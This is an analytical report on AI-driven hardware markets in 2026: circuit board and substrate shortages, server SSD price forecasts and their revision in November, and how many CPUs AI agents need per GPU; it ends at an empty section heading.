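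Equipment became scarce because so many companies were expanding at once. In July 2026, *PCB百億投資大戰 「拜託擴產」高階材料、設備成稀缺資源* (DIGITIMES, 2026) described an investment race that had made both high-end materials and equipment scarce. Within a week, *AI infrastructure orders extend PCB expansion race* (Wang, 2026) reported that land and factory space were scarce too. By September, equipment was replacing materials as the main limit on substrate supply, according to *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* (Wu, 2026), though DIGITIMES still named both materials and equipment as constraints in December.

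Unimicron's spending shows how companies respond to the delay. In July it raised its 2026 investment budget to NT$53.7 billion (about $1.7 billion), DIGITIMES reported in *欣興AI營收佔比2H26上看7成 加碼全年資本支出至537億元* (2026). AI products already made up more than 60% of its business. In October its board approved another NT$50.9 billion to order equipment in advance, according to 唐's *欣興暴賺再砸509億擴產！達人曝背後隱憂* (2026). Ordering early makes sense for one company, but when every company does it, the queue at the machine makers gets longer, and some of the orders may later be cancelled.

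Companies that paid for new plants in the last boom have reason to be careful in this one. In February 2022, Unimicron's finance chief, Michael Shen, told analysts that new equipment could take two to three years and that the company's capacity was full until at least 2027, the Taipei Times (2022) reported. Customers were already discussing orders for 2030. But by June 2024 the substrate shortage was over, and Tseng didn't expect another before the first quarter of 2026, according to a DIGITIMES headline from that month.

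### The new plants

Materials makers have announced many expansions, but few of them come with both a size and a starting date.

| Company | Product | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nittobo (apparently) | Glass cloth | Triple present capacity | Full effect in 2027 (t.media) |
| Grace Fabric, China | T-glass | Not given | 2027 (t.media) |
| Unnamed laminate supplier | Laminate | Triple present capacity | By 2028 (TechRadar) |
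| Panasonic Industry | AI-related capacity, including board materials | ¥92 billion | Reported November 2026 (Evertiq) |
| Doosan | Laminate, in Thailand | Not given | Reported May 2026 (Evertiq) |
| Ventec | Laminate, in Thailand | Not given | Opened by October 2026 (Evertiq) |
| Mitsui Kinzoku | Copper foil, in Malaysia | Not given | Production from April 2031 (Evertiq) |
| Main ABF substrate makers | Substrates | $19.1 billion over 2025–28 | 86% more capacity by 2028 than in 2025 (KGI) |

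The ¥150 billion cost in the Nittobo entry comes from t.media and may be ten times too high. Japanese reports usually count large sums in units of ¥100 million, and 150 of those make ¥15 billion. The same article lists the memory maker Nanya Technology among the new T-glass producers, but it should probably have listed the materials company Nan Ya Plastics.

Relief from the glass-cloth shortage seems to be coming later than the second half of 2026, the earliest t.media had expected any. In June Wang expected the shortage to last through 2027, and in July Didrik Bech of Confidee told Evertiq that he saw no increase in glass-cloth capacity before late 2027.

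Mitsui Kinzoku's foil plant will take even longer. Hart said that it and Panasonic's expansion would bring no meaningful relief before mid-2028, but the foil plant won't produce anything until almost three years after that.

Little of the new capacity is in Europe or the United States. The US makes about 3% of the world's boards and Europe 1–2%, according to 凤凰网. Europe's share was 13.8% in 2000. Despite the shortage, Unimicron is closing its plant in Geldern, Germany, which suggests that demand for AI boards does little to help factories that can't make them.

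The Association wants governments to extend their chip subsidies to advanced boards and substrates, approve new plants faster and pay for testing alternative materials. It also wants defense, aerospace, medical and critical infrastructure orders to be filled first. Paying for tests would probably help soonest, because an existing cloth or laminate can enter production as soon as customers accept it, while a subsidized board factory would still have to find laminate.

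### Whether relief can come before mid-2028

The Association predicted that boards would stay scarce until mid-2027 or later, with no meaningful relief before mid-2028, Evertiq reported. The Association wants subsidies, which gives it a reason to be pessimistic, but construction times support its forecast. A new laminate line takes 18 to 24 months from groundbreaking to volume production, according to Hart, so a line begun in November 2026 would reach volume production between May and November 2028. A machine with a 30-month wait, ordered the day Chien spoke, would arrive in April 2029. Starteam Global and Würth, which both sell boards, said in a September market analysis that they expected no significant easing before 2028.

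New plants also have to catch up with demand that is still rising. If supply is 20% short in 2027, it has to grow by 25% to meet that year's demand. The research firm Yole expects the market for boards with 18 or more layers to grow 15.7% a year through 2031. If demand for their materials grows at the same rate, supply would have to rise by 45% in one year to close the gap in 2028. That is possible for laminate if several suppliers expand as fast as the one that plans to triple its capacity. For substrates, KGI's figure of 39% demand growth raises the required increase to 74%, but KGI expects capacity to grow by an average of 23% a year.

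Based on supply alone, mid-2028 looks like a reasonable earliest date for relief from the circuit board shortage, but too early for the most advanced substrates. A few buyers may get relief sooner, because the plants under construction won't all open at once and companies with long-term agreements may receive the first output.

Falling demand could end the shortage much sooner, so the Association wants governments to support only plants that could survive such a fall. During the last substrate shortage, Unimicron said its capacity was full until a date that turned out to be more than two years after the shortage ended. Machines take as long to arrive now as they did then, so the main difference this time would have to be in the orders. AI companies are spending far more than the buyers of 2022 did, but nobody outside the supply chain can tell how many of their orders are duplicates.

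## Why did server SSD prices climb, and did the forecast of another 15–20% hold?

The outlook for flash turned from shortage to glut in November 2026, while board makers were still adding to their backlogs. Server SSD prices had nearly quadrupled in a year because companies running AI models needed far more storage and flash makers had added little capacity. In early October, TrendForce forecast that prices for all flash would rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter, and on October 30 it gave the same range for server SSDs. By mid-November it had cut the forecast for all flash to 8–13%. It apparently published no new figure for server SSDs, but their prices probably rose by less than 15%.

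### What AI systems keep on SSDs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. To choose the next token, it uses information from every earlier token in the conversation, a step called attention. This step requires two kinds of number lists for each earlier token, keys and values, which the model computes separately in each of its layers. The lists stay the same for the rest of the conversation, so the server saves them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

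The cache grows with every token. In a model with 80 layers that stores 8 keys and 8 values per layer, each with 128 numbers of 2 bytes, every token adds 80 × 16 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 33 GB. A GPU with 192 GB of HBM could hold five such conversations, with little room left for the model.

If the server deletes the cache, it has to process the whole conversation again when the user returns. A model with 70 billion parameters needs at least two operations per parameter for each token, or 14 quadrillion for 100,000 tokens. A GPU that performs a quadrillion useful operations a second would need 14 seconds. An SSD that reads 14 GB a second can return the saved 33 GB in less than 2.5 seconds, and the GPU can do other work meanwhile.

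AI agents build up long conversations with many pauses, because they wait for programs to finish before resuming a task. Agents that reuse earlier results and search outside databases were a main reason flash demand grew, according to 박 (2026) in *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*. Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, were promoting a way to save on costly GPU memory by moving the less urgent part of the cache to large SSDs, according to 张 in *中美AI共振！下半年企业级硬盘（eSSD）需求将激增*.

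The outside databases take up a lot of space too. A model converts each passage of text into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,024 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the system converts it the same way and fetches the passages with the nearest vectors. At 4 bytes per number, the vectors for a billion passages take up 4.1 TB, not counting the text or the index that speeds up the search. Keeping all of this in DRAM would cost far more than keeping it on SSDs.

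Companies that train AI models use SSDs to store the text and images the models learn from, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model saved in case a machine fails. But training was no longer the main source of growth. By the third quarter of 2025, demand was spreading to running finished models, and American cloud companies were also adding ordinary servers, according to TrendForce's *Enterprise SSD Prices and Shipments Surge in 3Q25, Industry Revenue Climbs 28%* (2025).

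### Fast flash and dense flash

A flash cell stores data as an amount of electric charge. TLC flash uses 8 levels of charge, which gives three bits per cell. QLC flash uses 16 levels, which gives four bits, so the same number of cells holds a third more data and each gigabyte costs less. But the finer levels take longer to set and read, so QLC is slower, especially for writing. Wear also blurs these levels sooner, so QLC survives fewer rewrites.

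TLC suits data that changes constantly, such as the cache of a conversation in progress, while QLC suits large collections that a system reads often but rarely rewrites, such as search databases. The division isn't strict, since the Chinese schemes that 张 described put cache data on fast QLC drives. TrendForce said the KV cache and search databases raised demand for both types, according to 钛媒体's *机构：Q3全球前五大NAND Flash品牌商营收季增25.2%，AI需求成核心引擎* (2026). When American cloud companies raised their server SSD orders in September 2026, most of the growth was in QLC, according to 证券时报's *集邦咨询：Enterprise SSD第四季价格预估将持续上行*.

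Drives also grew in capacity. The research firm Techno Systems Research expected shipments of 73.62 million server SSDs in 2026, about 30% more than in 2025, according to 快科技's *一年翻四倍！SSD价格已六连涨* (2026). Evertiq reported that TrendForce expected demand, measured in bits, to grow by more than 80%. If both forecasts are right, the average server SSD sold in 2026 holds nearly 40% more data than one sold in 2025.

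### Price and volume

TrendForce at first underestimated how much server SSD prices would rise. Its *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 4Q25* (2025) reports that contract prices rose by more than 20% in the last quarter of 2025, when a shortage of hard disks was also sending buyers to SSDs. TrendForce expected a further rise of nearly 20% in the first quarter of 2026. It raised its estimate for that quarter to more than 50% in *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 1Q26*, which names double ordering as one of the causes. The final figure, in *(Revised) Enterprise SSD Contract Price 1Q26*, was above 70%. By then buyers were accepting record prices and starting to negotiate long-term agreements.

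In the second quarter, prices rose another 48–53% (TrendForce, *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 2Q26*), and the five largest makers' revenue from server SSDs doubled to $37.59 billion (TrendForce, *Higher Prices and Shipments Drive Top Five Enterprise SSD Vendors’ Revenue*, 2026). In the third quarter, prices rose nearly 20% and revenue rose 48.2% to $55.69 billion, according to TrendForce figures reported by 권 (*AI발 기업용 SSD 매출 48%↑…삼성전자·SK하이닉스 1·2위*, 2026).

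Revenue is price times volume, so dividing the growth in revenue by the growth in price gives a rough figure for volume:

| Quarter | Contract price of server SSDs | Revenue of the top five makers | Implied growth in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4Q25 | Up more than 20% | $9.9 billion, up 51.7% | Up to 26% |
| 1Q26 | Up more than 70% | About $18.8 billion, up about 90% | Up to 12% or so |
| 2Q26 | Up 48–53% | $37.59 billion, doubled | About 33% |
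| 3Q26 | Up nearly 20% | $55.69 billion, up 48.2% | At least 23% |

Together, the four price rises took server SSDs to about 3.7 times their price a year earlier. Prices of ordinary drives rose at least as much. The contract price of a 256 GB drive, a size used in PCs, roughly quadrupled over the same year, from $33.30 to $134.20, according to Nikkei figures reported by 快科技. It rose despite weak demand for PCs because flash makers were giving priority to servers.

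The market for all flash grew much less in volume. Revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026 on only 6% more bits, according to *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026), from the research firm Counterpoint. The average price per bit therefore rose by 16% (1.23 / 1.06 = 1.16). Choi attributed almost all of the extra revenue to price. This slightly overstates the effect of price, since 6% more bits would have brought in about a quarter of the increase even at unchanged prices.

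Volume contributed at least as much as price to the growth in server SSD revenue. Server SSD volume also grew about four times as fast as total flash volume, so shipments to other buyers probably shrank in the third quarter. They must have shrunk if server SSDs took more than about 25% of all flash bits in the second quarter, which is very likely because server SSDs brought in more than half of the five makers' flash revenue.

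These calculations are approximate because contract prices cover new deals, while revenue also includes sales under older agreements. Makers also changed what they sold. SK Hynix, for example, shipped about as many bits as in the previous quarter, but its average price rose by slightly more than 20% because more of those bits went into server SSDs, Choi wrote. Part of the 16% rise for all flash therefore comes from a more expensive mix of products.

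### Who forecast 15–20%

TrendForce first published the 15–20% range at the start of October, as its forecast for the rise in contract prices across all flash from the third quarter to the fourth. In the Chinese version, reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), TrendForce said AI demand was speeding up while consumer demand was low, but consumer prices were rising too. It expected price growth to accelerate for only one kind of memory, server SSDs. Evertiq reported that makers had already promised most of the additional supply, leaving little for the open market.

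In a report dated October 30, TrendForce made a separate forecast that server SSD contract prices would rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter, according to 中财网's *存储厂商酝酿新一轮涨价 先涨的是企业级* (2026). North American customers were ordering more and generally accepted the increases. Chinese customers resisted them because they earned little revenue from AI and were short of GPUs.

The "another 15–20%" reported in November was a real forecast for server SSDs, but it was less bullish than it looked. If server SSDs were rising faster than other flash, their range should have been higher than the one TrendForce gave for all flash four weeks earlier, and it wasn't. Either TrendForce expected other flash to rise just as fast, or it had already become more cautious. The forecast also implied no acceleration, since prices had risen by nearly 20% in the third quarter.

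In July, TrendForce also expected price gains to cool further because more supply was reaching the market and there were fewer urgent orders, according to its *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 3Q26* (2026). It changed its mind in September, when American cloud companies raised their orders within two weeks. It then expected fourth-quarter orders to beat the third-quarter record, 证券时报 reported.

### The turn in November

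The first warning came from Kioxia, which expected a nearly flat next quarter, *Kioxia's AI storage boom faces a test as pricing gains moderate* (Hsiao, 2026) reported on November 2. Kioxia's average flash price had risen by about 70% in the second quarter and about 20% in the third, according to 中财网. Three days later, suppliers said demand remained but flash prices could no longer rise after about 18 months of increases, according to *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026).

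Chinese storage companies described a similar market on November 11, according to 凤凰网. They said makers' official prices had risen only slightly in the fourth quarter, mostly for server products. One company that assembles drives said none of the wafers it bought had risen in price and some had become cheaper.

On November 12, however, 东方财富网's *存储原厂四季度官方价格仍呈上涨态势 行业景气度有望延续* (2026) reported that Avril Wu, a senior analyst at TrendForce, expected the upturn in memory chips to last into 2027. Her forecast covered memory as a whole, so it could still hold for DRAM.

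A week later, TrendForce lowered its forecast for the fourth-quarter rise in overall flash prices to 8–13%. It expected contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and all flash products to get cheaper from the second quarter, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) put the first fall in the second quarter, probably because TrendForce expected the decline to reach every product then.

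Spot prices were already falling. TechSpot put the drop at about 20% in two weeks, although the Seoul Economic Daily story it linked to apparently gave a month. Bank of America figures in the same article show the price of a 512-gigabit flash chip, sold on the wafer, down as much as 32% from the previous quarter, to $14.30. *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026) reports that it was $13.79 by November 23. Large cloud companies buy few of their SSDs at spot prices, so these prices reflect consumer demand more than server demand. But distributors who cut prices to clear their stocks evidently don't expect to sell for more later.

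In December TrendForce expected average flash prices to rise only slightly in the fourth quarter, according to IT之家's *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026). It also expected the average price in the fourth quarter of 2027 to be 20–25% lower than a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *TrendForce：预计到2027年第四季度 NAND平均售价将较今年第四季度累计下降20%—25%* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Product | What TrendForce expected |
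|---|---|---|
| July 29 | Server SSDs | Price gains cool further |
| September 21 | Server SSDs | Record orders and rising prices in the fourth quarter |
| October 2 | All flash | Contract prices up 15–20% in the fourth quarter |
| October 30 | Server SSDs | Contract prices up 15–20% in the fourth quarter |
| November 19 | All flash | Contract prices up 8–13% in the fourth quarter, then down 0–5% |
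| December 1 | All flash | Average price down 20–25% over 2027 |
| December 2 | All flash | Average price up slightly in the fourth quarter |
| December 7 | Server SSDs | Slower growth in shipments and prices in the fourth quarter |

### Whether the server SSD forecast held

The forecast for all flash clearly failed, since TrendForce replaced it halfway through the quarter. TrendForce said in December that price growth for server SSDs would slow, but that doesn't show whether the server SSD forecast held, because a rise of 15–19% would also be slower than the third quarter's.

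The lower forecast for all flash, a rise of 8–13%, could still be consistent with a 15–20% rise for server SSDs. In the third quarter, server SSDs brought in $55.69 billion of the five listed makers' $86.25 billion in flash revenue, or 65%. At that share, the two forecasts would imply that prices for other flash were between flat and 5% lower, which fits what the Chinese drive assemblers were seeing.

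The December forecast is harder to reconcile with a slight rise in average flash selling prices. If that rise was 3% and server SSD prices went up by 15%, other flash prices would have to fall by about 19% in a single quarter, a steep drop given that contract prices were still rising in the summer. If server SSD prices went up by 10%, other flash prices would fall by about 10%. Average selling prices also depend on the mix of products and on older agreements, so they can rise less than new contract prices. A rise of 10–15% for server SSDs seems most likely, but a final figure just inside the forecast range would not be surprising.

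### Why Chinese companies cut and American ones added

A cloud company has little use for more SSDs without GPUs to go with them. Chinese companies were short of GPUs because of American export rules and China's own restrictions on buying foreign GPUs. The United States was also tightening its rules on Southeast Asian data centers and rented computing power, which Chinese companies had used to get around the shortage. TrendForce expected these rules to sharply reduce Chinese demand for server SSDs in the fourth quarter, 권 reported in December.

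Chinese companies had also built up large stocks of SSDs in the third quarter. Stockpiling exaggerates both a rise in demand and the fall that follows. A company that uses 100 drives a quarter might buy 130 in one quarter to build a reserve, then 70 in the next as it runs the reserve down. Its orders would drop by 46% even though it used as many drives as before.

Money was also tight for Chinese AI companies. According to Evertiq, they were undercutting each other's per-token prices and earning less from AI than they had hoped. Around the middle of the fourth quarter, they began to cut their orders for 2027, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*.

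This was a quick reversal. In September, 张 had said that Chinese use of SSDs for the KV cache was one of two forces that would drive demand in the second half of the year. Using SSDs this way reduces the GPU memory needed per conversation, which makes it attractive when GPUs are scarce. But GPUs still limit how many conversations a company can run, and each conversation uses a limited amount of storage.

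American cloud companies had GPUs and were already building the data centers for their AI agent and general-purpose server projects, so they raised their forecasts for 2027 again. Their additional SSD orders were smaller than the Chinese cuts, but in DRAM, American buyers took all the memory that Chinese companies gave up.

Flash makers were also due to produce more. TrendForce expected output to grow 25–30% in bits in 2027 and capital spending to rise 26.7%, to $29.9 billion. Most makers were moving to chips with more layers of cells and to QLC, both of which yield more bits per wafer. China's Yangtze Memory (YMTC), third in the world by bits shipped, had slightly trimmed its expansion plans, TechSpot reported. It had also become more flexible in price negotiations, according to 권.

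### Can long-term agreements hold prices up?

The best argument against a steep fall in prices is that most flash makers have committed half of their 2027 capacity under long-term agreements. TrendForce reported this on December 2, two weeks after forecasting a glut. It added that makers were moving capacity to DRAM and HBM and had little interest in expanding flash production. The planned $29.9 billion of capital spending supports this, since it is only about 7% of the flash revenue TrendForce expects in 2027.

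But if agreements cover half the output, the whole surplus falls on the other half. Suppose makers can produce 100 units and have promised 50 under agreements, but buyers want only 95 in total. The 5 surplus units are 5% of total output but 10% of what the makers still have to sell. Prices outside the agreements could therefore fall further than they would have if there were no agreements.

Some long-term agreements for server DRAM keep the price within a range, which was limiting a few sellers' price increases in the fourth quarter, according to 蘇. A similar range for flash would slow the fall in prices if it has a floor. If it has only a ceiling, or if the price follows the market each quarter, the maker is still guaranteed a sale, but the price can fall with the market.

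Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company had already sold 75% of its planned output for 2027, according to Lilly (2026), in *Cheaper SSDs Could Return in 2027, Though Micron Is 75% Sold Out*. That figure covers all of Micron's chips, including DRAM and HBM, which TrendForce also expects to stay scarce. Micron would also be among the last flash makers to notice a drop in Chinese or consumer orders. It withdrew from the Chinese market early, as 권 noted, and server SSDs made up about 80% of its flash revenue in the third quarter, compared with about 44% at Kioxia.

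In a report of September 21, the bank Citi forecast that the flash shortage would grow from 0.8% in 2026 to 6.1% in 2027, as demand rose by 29% and supply by only 21%, according to 张. It expected demand for server SSDs alone to grow by 52.9%. Its figures for 2028 are odd, because demand growth of 33% and supply growth of 25% should widen the shortage to about 12%, yet Citi put it at 5.5%.

Citi and TrendForce disagree partly about supply. If supply grew by 25–30%, as TrendForce expects, rather than Citi's 21%, the 2027 shortage would shrink to between zero and 4%, even if demand grew as fast as Citi expected. A glut would also require weaker demand than that, and Citi published its forecast before Chinese companies cut their orders and the consumer market weakened further. On balance, TrendForce's November forecast is more convincing, although TrendForce had changed its view of the market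 twice since July. That view could change again if China loosened its policy on foreign GPUs or the stock reductions ended early.

Flash makers' revenue could grow in 2027 even if prices fall. TrendForce lowered its revenue forecast for the year to $419.3 billion, which is still 29% above 2026, 권 reported. With 25–30% more bits, that implies an average price per bit between 1% lower and 3% higher than in 2026. The average can stay level even if prices fall every quarter of 2027, because flash was much cheaper in early 2026 than at the end of that year.

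If contract prices fall by 2–3% in the first quarter of 2027, they would have to drop by about 7% a quarter for the rest of the year to match the 20–25% fall TrendForce estimates for 2027. Buyers would still pay far more than before the boom. According to Choi, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about five times that of a year earlier on 14% more bits, so the average price per bit was about 4.4 times as high. After a slight rise in the fourth quarter and the fall TrendForce estimates, the price would be about three and a half times its level in the third quarter of 2025.

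## Why do AI agents need so many CPUs?

The AI agents that filled server SSDs with saved conversations also need CPUs, because the model on the GPU only writes commands and a CPU has to carry them out. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, work outside the model took from about 10% to 90% of an agent's time, depending on the task. Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI systems had gone from one CPU per eight GPUs to one per four and were moving toward one per GPU. The need for CPUs is very probably rising, but one per GPU was a forecast, and the right ratio depends on what the agents do and how many of them operators run on each CPU.

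### One task, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop shows the wrong delivery date.

| Step | What happens | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The server receives the request, converts the text into tokens and puts it in a queue | CPU |
| 2 | The model reads the tokens and writes a plan, then a command to search the shop's files | GPU |
| 3 | The agent software checks that the command is allowed and passes it on | CPU |
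| 4 | A search program goes through the files | CPU, reading from an SSD |
| 5 | The agent software adds the results to the conversation, and the server converts them into tokens | CPU |
| 6 | The model reads the results and writes a correction | GPU |
| 7 | The agent software applies the correction, rebuilds the shop's program and runs its tests | CPU, often several cores |
| 8 | A test fails, and the model gets the error message and tries again | CPU, then GPU |

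*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) divides the work between the processors in the same way. A single request can lead to many such rounds. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran 4,641 requests through ten agent applications and recorded an average of 14 model calls and 25 tool calls per request.

CPUs also have to keep the GPUs supplied with work. They convert text into tokens, schedule requests and start each piece of GPU work. Servers with several GPUs run at least one CPU process for each GPU. When many requests arrive together, these jobs compete for CPU cores and the expensive GPUs have to wait, according to *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026).

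Steps 4 and 7 take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, so that an agent's mistakes can't damage anything outside it. The sandbox usually lasts for the whole task and holds its cores and memory even while the model is writing. Training agents also requires sandboxes, because developers have a model attempt tasks repeatedly and reward the attempts that succeed. *TideSand* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes DSec, a system DeepSeek built to manage sandboxes for this kind of training.

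### How long agents wait for the CPU

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown. The five researchers, two from Intel and three from the Georgia Institute of Technology, timed five kinds of agent on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and a cheaper Nvidia GPU, and the other had a 72-core Nvidia CPU and a faster H200 GPU.

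| Task | Main work outside the model | Share of time, slower GPU | Share of time, faster GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, large molecules | Calculating the molecules' shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from documents | Searching 115 GB of text | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Answering questions from the web | Summarizing pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Programming | Running commands and programs | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
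| Mathematics | Calling an online calculator | About 12% | About 23% |

The CPU's share of the time mostly grew on the machine with the faster GPU. If a programming task spends 38 seconds running commands on the CPU and 62 seconds running the model on the GPU, a GPU three times as fast raises the CPU's share from 38% to 65%, although the CPU does no extra work. That GPU can also serve three times as many agents, which together need three times as many CPU cores. Each new generation of GPUs therefore increases the number of cores needed per GPU, even if the agents stay the same.

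Some of the study's choices increased the CPU's share of the running time. The document agent compared each question with every passage, which is slower than using an index. The web agent summarized pages with a simple CPU program, although many real systems would use a language model on a GPU. All the models were small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the GPU finished its work quickly.

Chang and colleagues, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Alibaba and ByteDance, had less reason to favor CPUs. In five of the ten applications they studied, work outside the language model took about as much time as the model, or more. For an agent that operates a desktop computer, the sandbox alone took more than 70% of the time. But not all of this work ran on CPUs. A research agent spent 90% of its time running experiments, and its sandboxes had their own GPUs.

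A long wait doesn't always mean a busy processor, either. Agents that search the web spend most of their time waiting for other companies' servers, while some other agents slow down badly when they compete for local cores, according to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026). Programming agents fall in between because they also depend on disks. These timings show where faster CPUs would help, but not how many CPUs a data center should buy.

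### How many agents fit on a CPU

One programming agent rarely keeps more than one core busy for long. At Brown University, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues replayed 39 programming tasks with recorded model answers, so that every run contained the same commands (*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, 2026). The CPU's part of the median task took 11.1 seconds on one core and 10.8 on four. With eight agents on eight cores, it rose to 13.4 seconds, probably because the agents were competing for shared cache and memory. The test used a desktop processor, so the slowdown could differ on a server chip.

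Data centers therefore need many cores mainly because they run many agents. *Beyond Energy* (2026), a study of the environmental costs of running models, gave each agent 1.5 logical cores and 12 GB of memory, based on observed use. Many server CPUs present each physical core to programs as two logical cores, so a CPU with 128 physical cores would have 256 logical ones, enough for about 170 such agents. A data center would then need one of these CPUs per GPU if each GPU serves about 170 agents at a time, or one per eight GPUs if each serves about 21.

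Either number is possible. Raj and colleagues found that an H200 running a small model did more work as simultaneous requests rose to about 256, after which the gains tailed off. Large models and long conversations leave memory for far fewer requests. Chang and colleagues measured up to 11 GB of KV cache for one programming session. At that size, a GPU with 192 GB of memory could hold 17 sessions if the model took no space, which suggests fewer than one CPU per eight GPUs. Moving idle caches to SSDs makes room for more sessions. The agents' own memory use is another limit, since 170 agents would need 2 TB of DRAM.

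### From one per eight to one for one

On Intel's earnings call of April 23, 2026, Tan said the ratio for running finished models "used to be 1:8, and now it's 1:4", and he thought it was moving "towards parity or even better", according to The Stack. The prepared remarks in Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) gave no figure and described the ratio only as "moving back towards the CPU". TrendForce's *Intel Says AI Inference Pushes CPU Ratio From 1:8 Toward 1:1* (2026) also said the ratio could eventually reach 1:1.

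Intel's finance chief, Dave Zinsner, explained the numbers differently, saying there were seven or eight GPUs per CPU for training models and three or four for running them, Fortune (2026) reported. On his account, the average changes as companies train less and run more, even if both ratios stay the same. If half the GPUs have one CPU per eight and half have one per four, the average is one per 5.3. At those ratios, even a complete shift from training to running models would only double the number of CPUs per GPU. Reaching one CPU per GPU would take another fourfold increase, presumably from agents.

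A company with 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 CPUs at the old ratio, 25,000 at the April ratio and 100,000 at parity. Most of the increase in Tan's claim had therefore not happened yet.

### Counting chips, cores or money

Nvidia's machines don't match the first half of Tan's history. Its DGX H100 server of 2022 has eight GPUs and two CPUs, so one CPU per four GPUs was already common before agents were. The GB200 NVL72 has one CPU for every two GPUs, as does its successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 36 Vera CPUs and 72 Rubin GPUs. The GH200, the faster machine in the study by Raj and colleagues, pairs one CPU with one GPU. Tan may have had other companies' machines in mind.

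The ratio of CPUs to GPUs also depends on what counts as a chip. Each Rubin GPU consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package, so Vera Rubin has one CPU for every two GPUs, or one for every four of those pieces.

Cores are a better measure than chips of how many agents a system can host, because the number of cores per CPU varies so much. Intel showed a server CPU with 256 cores in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Diamonds, Crescents and Wildcats*, while Vera has 88. If the company with 100,000 GPUs bought 12,500 of Intel's chips, it would have 3.2 million cores. If it bought 100,000 Vera chips, eight times as many, it would have 8.8 million cores, less than three times as many.

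Real clusters differ even more than these designs. A Harvard research cluster has 122,000 CPU cores and 2,000 GPUs, or 61 cores per GPU, according to *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026). Agents made up a minority of its users in July 2026 but a substantial share of its jobs. *SwarmX* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster for agents at the Chinese internet company Tencent with nearly 1,000 GPUs and a million CPU cores. With 128-core chips, that would be about eight CPUs per GPU, the reverse of the old ratio. The core count is uncertain because the paper elsewhere mentions several million, and some of the cores may do unrelated work.

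| System | GPUs per CPU | CPU cores per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX H100 | 4 | 14 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 1 | 72 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 2 | 36 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 2 | 44 |
| Eight GPUs with one 256-core CPU (hypothetical) | 8 | 32 |
| Harvard cluster | Not given | 61 |
| Tencent cluster | Not given | About 1,000 |

The Nvidia figures cover only CPUs in the same system as the GPUs, but agents' sandboxes often run on separate servers, as they did in *Beyond Energy*. If a cloud company installed 36 more CPUs in ordinary servers for every NVL72, it would have as many CPUs as GPUs without any change to Nvidia's design. This seems the most likely way to reach equal numbers, and it fits Evertiq's report that cloud companies were building more general-purpose servers for agents.

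The change is smaller in dollar terms. If a GPU costs $40,000 and a CPU $10,000, CPUs rise from 3% of combined spending with one CPU per eight GPUs to 20% with one per GPU. CPUs can take a much larger share of spending at companies that rent computing power. Li and colleagues estimated the cost of running agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks carried out with typed commands. CPUs and memory for the sandboxes made up 16% of the total with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, 34% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74% with GPT-6 Luna.

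Cheaper models explain much of the trend. Among models that reach a set score on an earlier version of the test, the lowest price per million tokens fell from $4.50 for those released in November 2025 to $0.11 for those released in July 2026. Amazon's rental price for CPUs hardly changed. CPUs can therefore make up a growing share of the bill even when an agent uses no more of them.

### Could better software do with fewer?

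Much of the CPU capacity set aside for agents is idle. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that load drops while the model writes, then jumps for a few seconds when a tool runs. Reserving enough cores for the peaks wastes most of them, but planning for the average load risks slow or failed commands.

Li and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, replayed recorded agents on a 64-core server to measure how much reserved CPU capacity goes unused. When every sandbox had its full allotment reserved, one set of scientific tasks used only 23% of the CPU on average over six hours. Their system, TideSand, lets sandboxes share cores and briefly holds back a model's reply if too few cores are free. The agent can't tell this delay from a slow model. TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as full reservation did, and commands ran at nearly their normal speed.

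If the company with 100,000 CPUs had reserved cores this way, a fourfold gain would bring the number down to 25,000, which matches the ratio Tan gave for April. Actual savings would probably be smaller, because DeepSeek's DSec and some commercial sandbox services already let agents share cores. Sharing can also distort test results. In a test where agents try to make programs run faster, simply letting sandboxes compete for cores changed the agents' scores by an average of 77%. TideSand reduced the error to 4%.

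Software could also waste less GPU time, which would push the ratio the other way. Raj and colleagues limited how many CPU-heavy requests ran at once and got up to 1.7 times as much work out of the same machine.

### What the CPU sellers say

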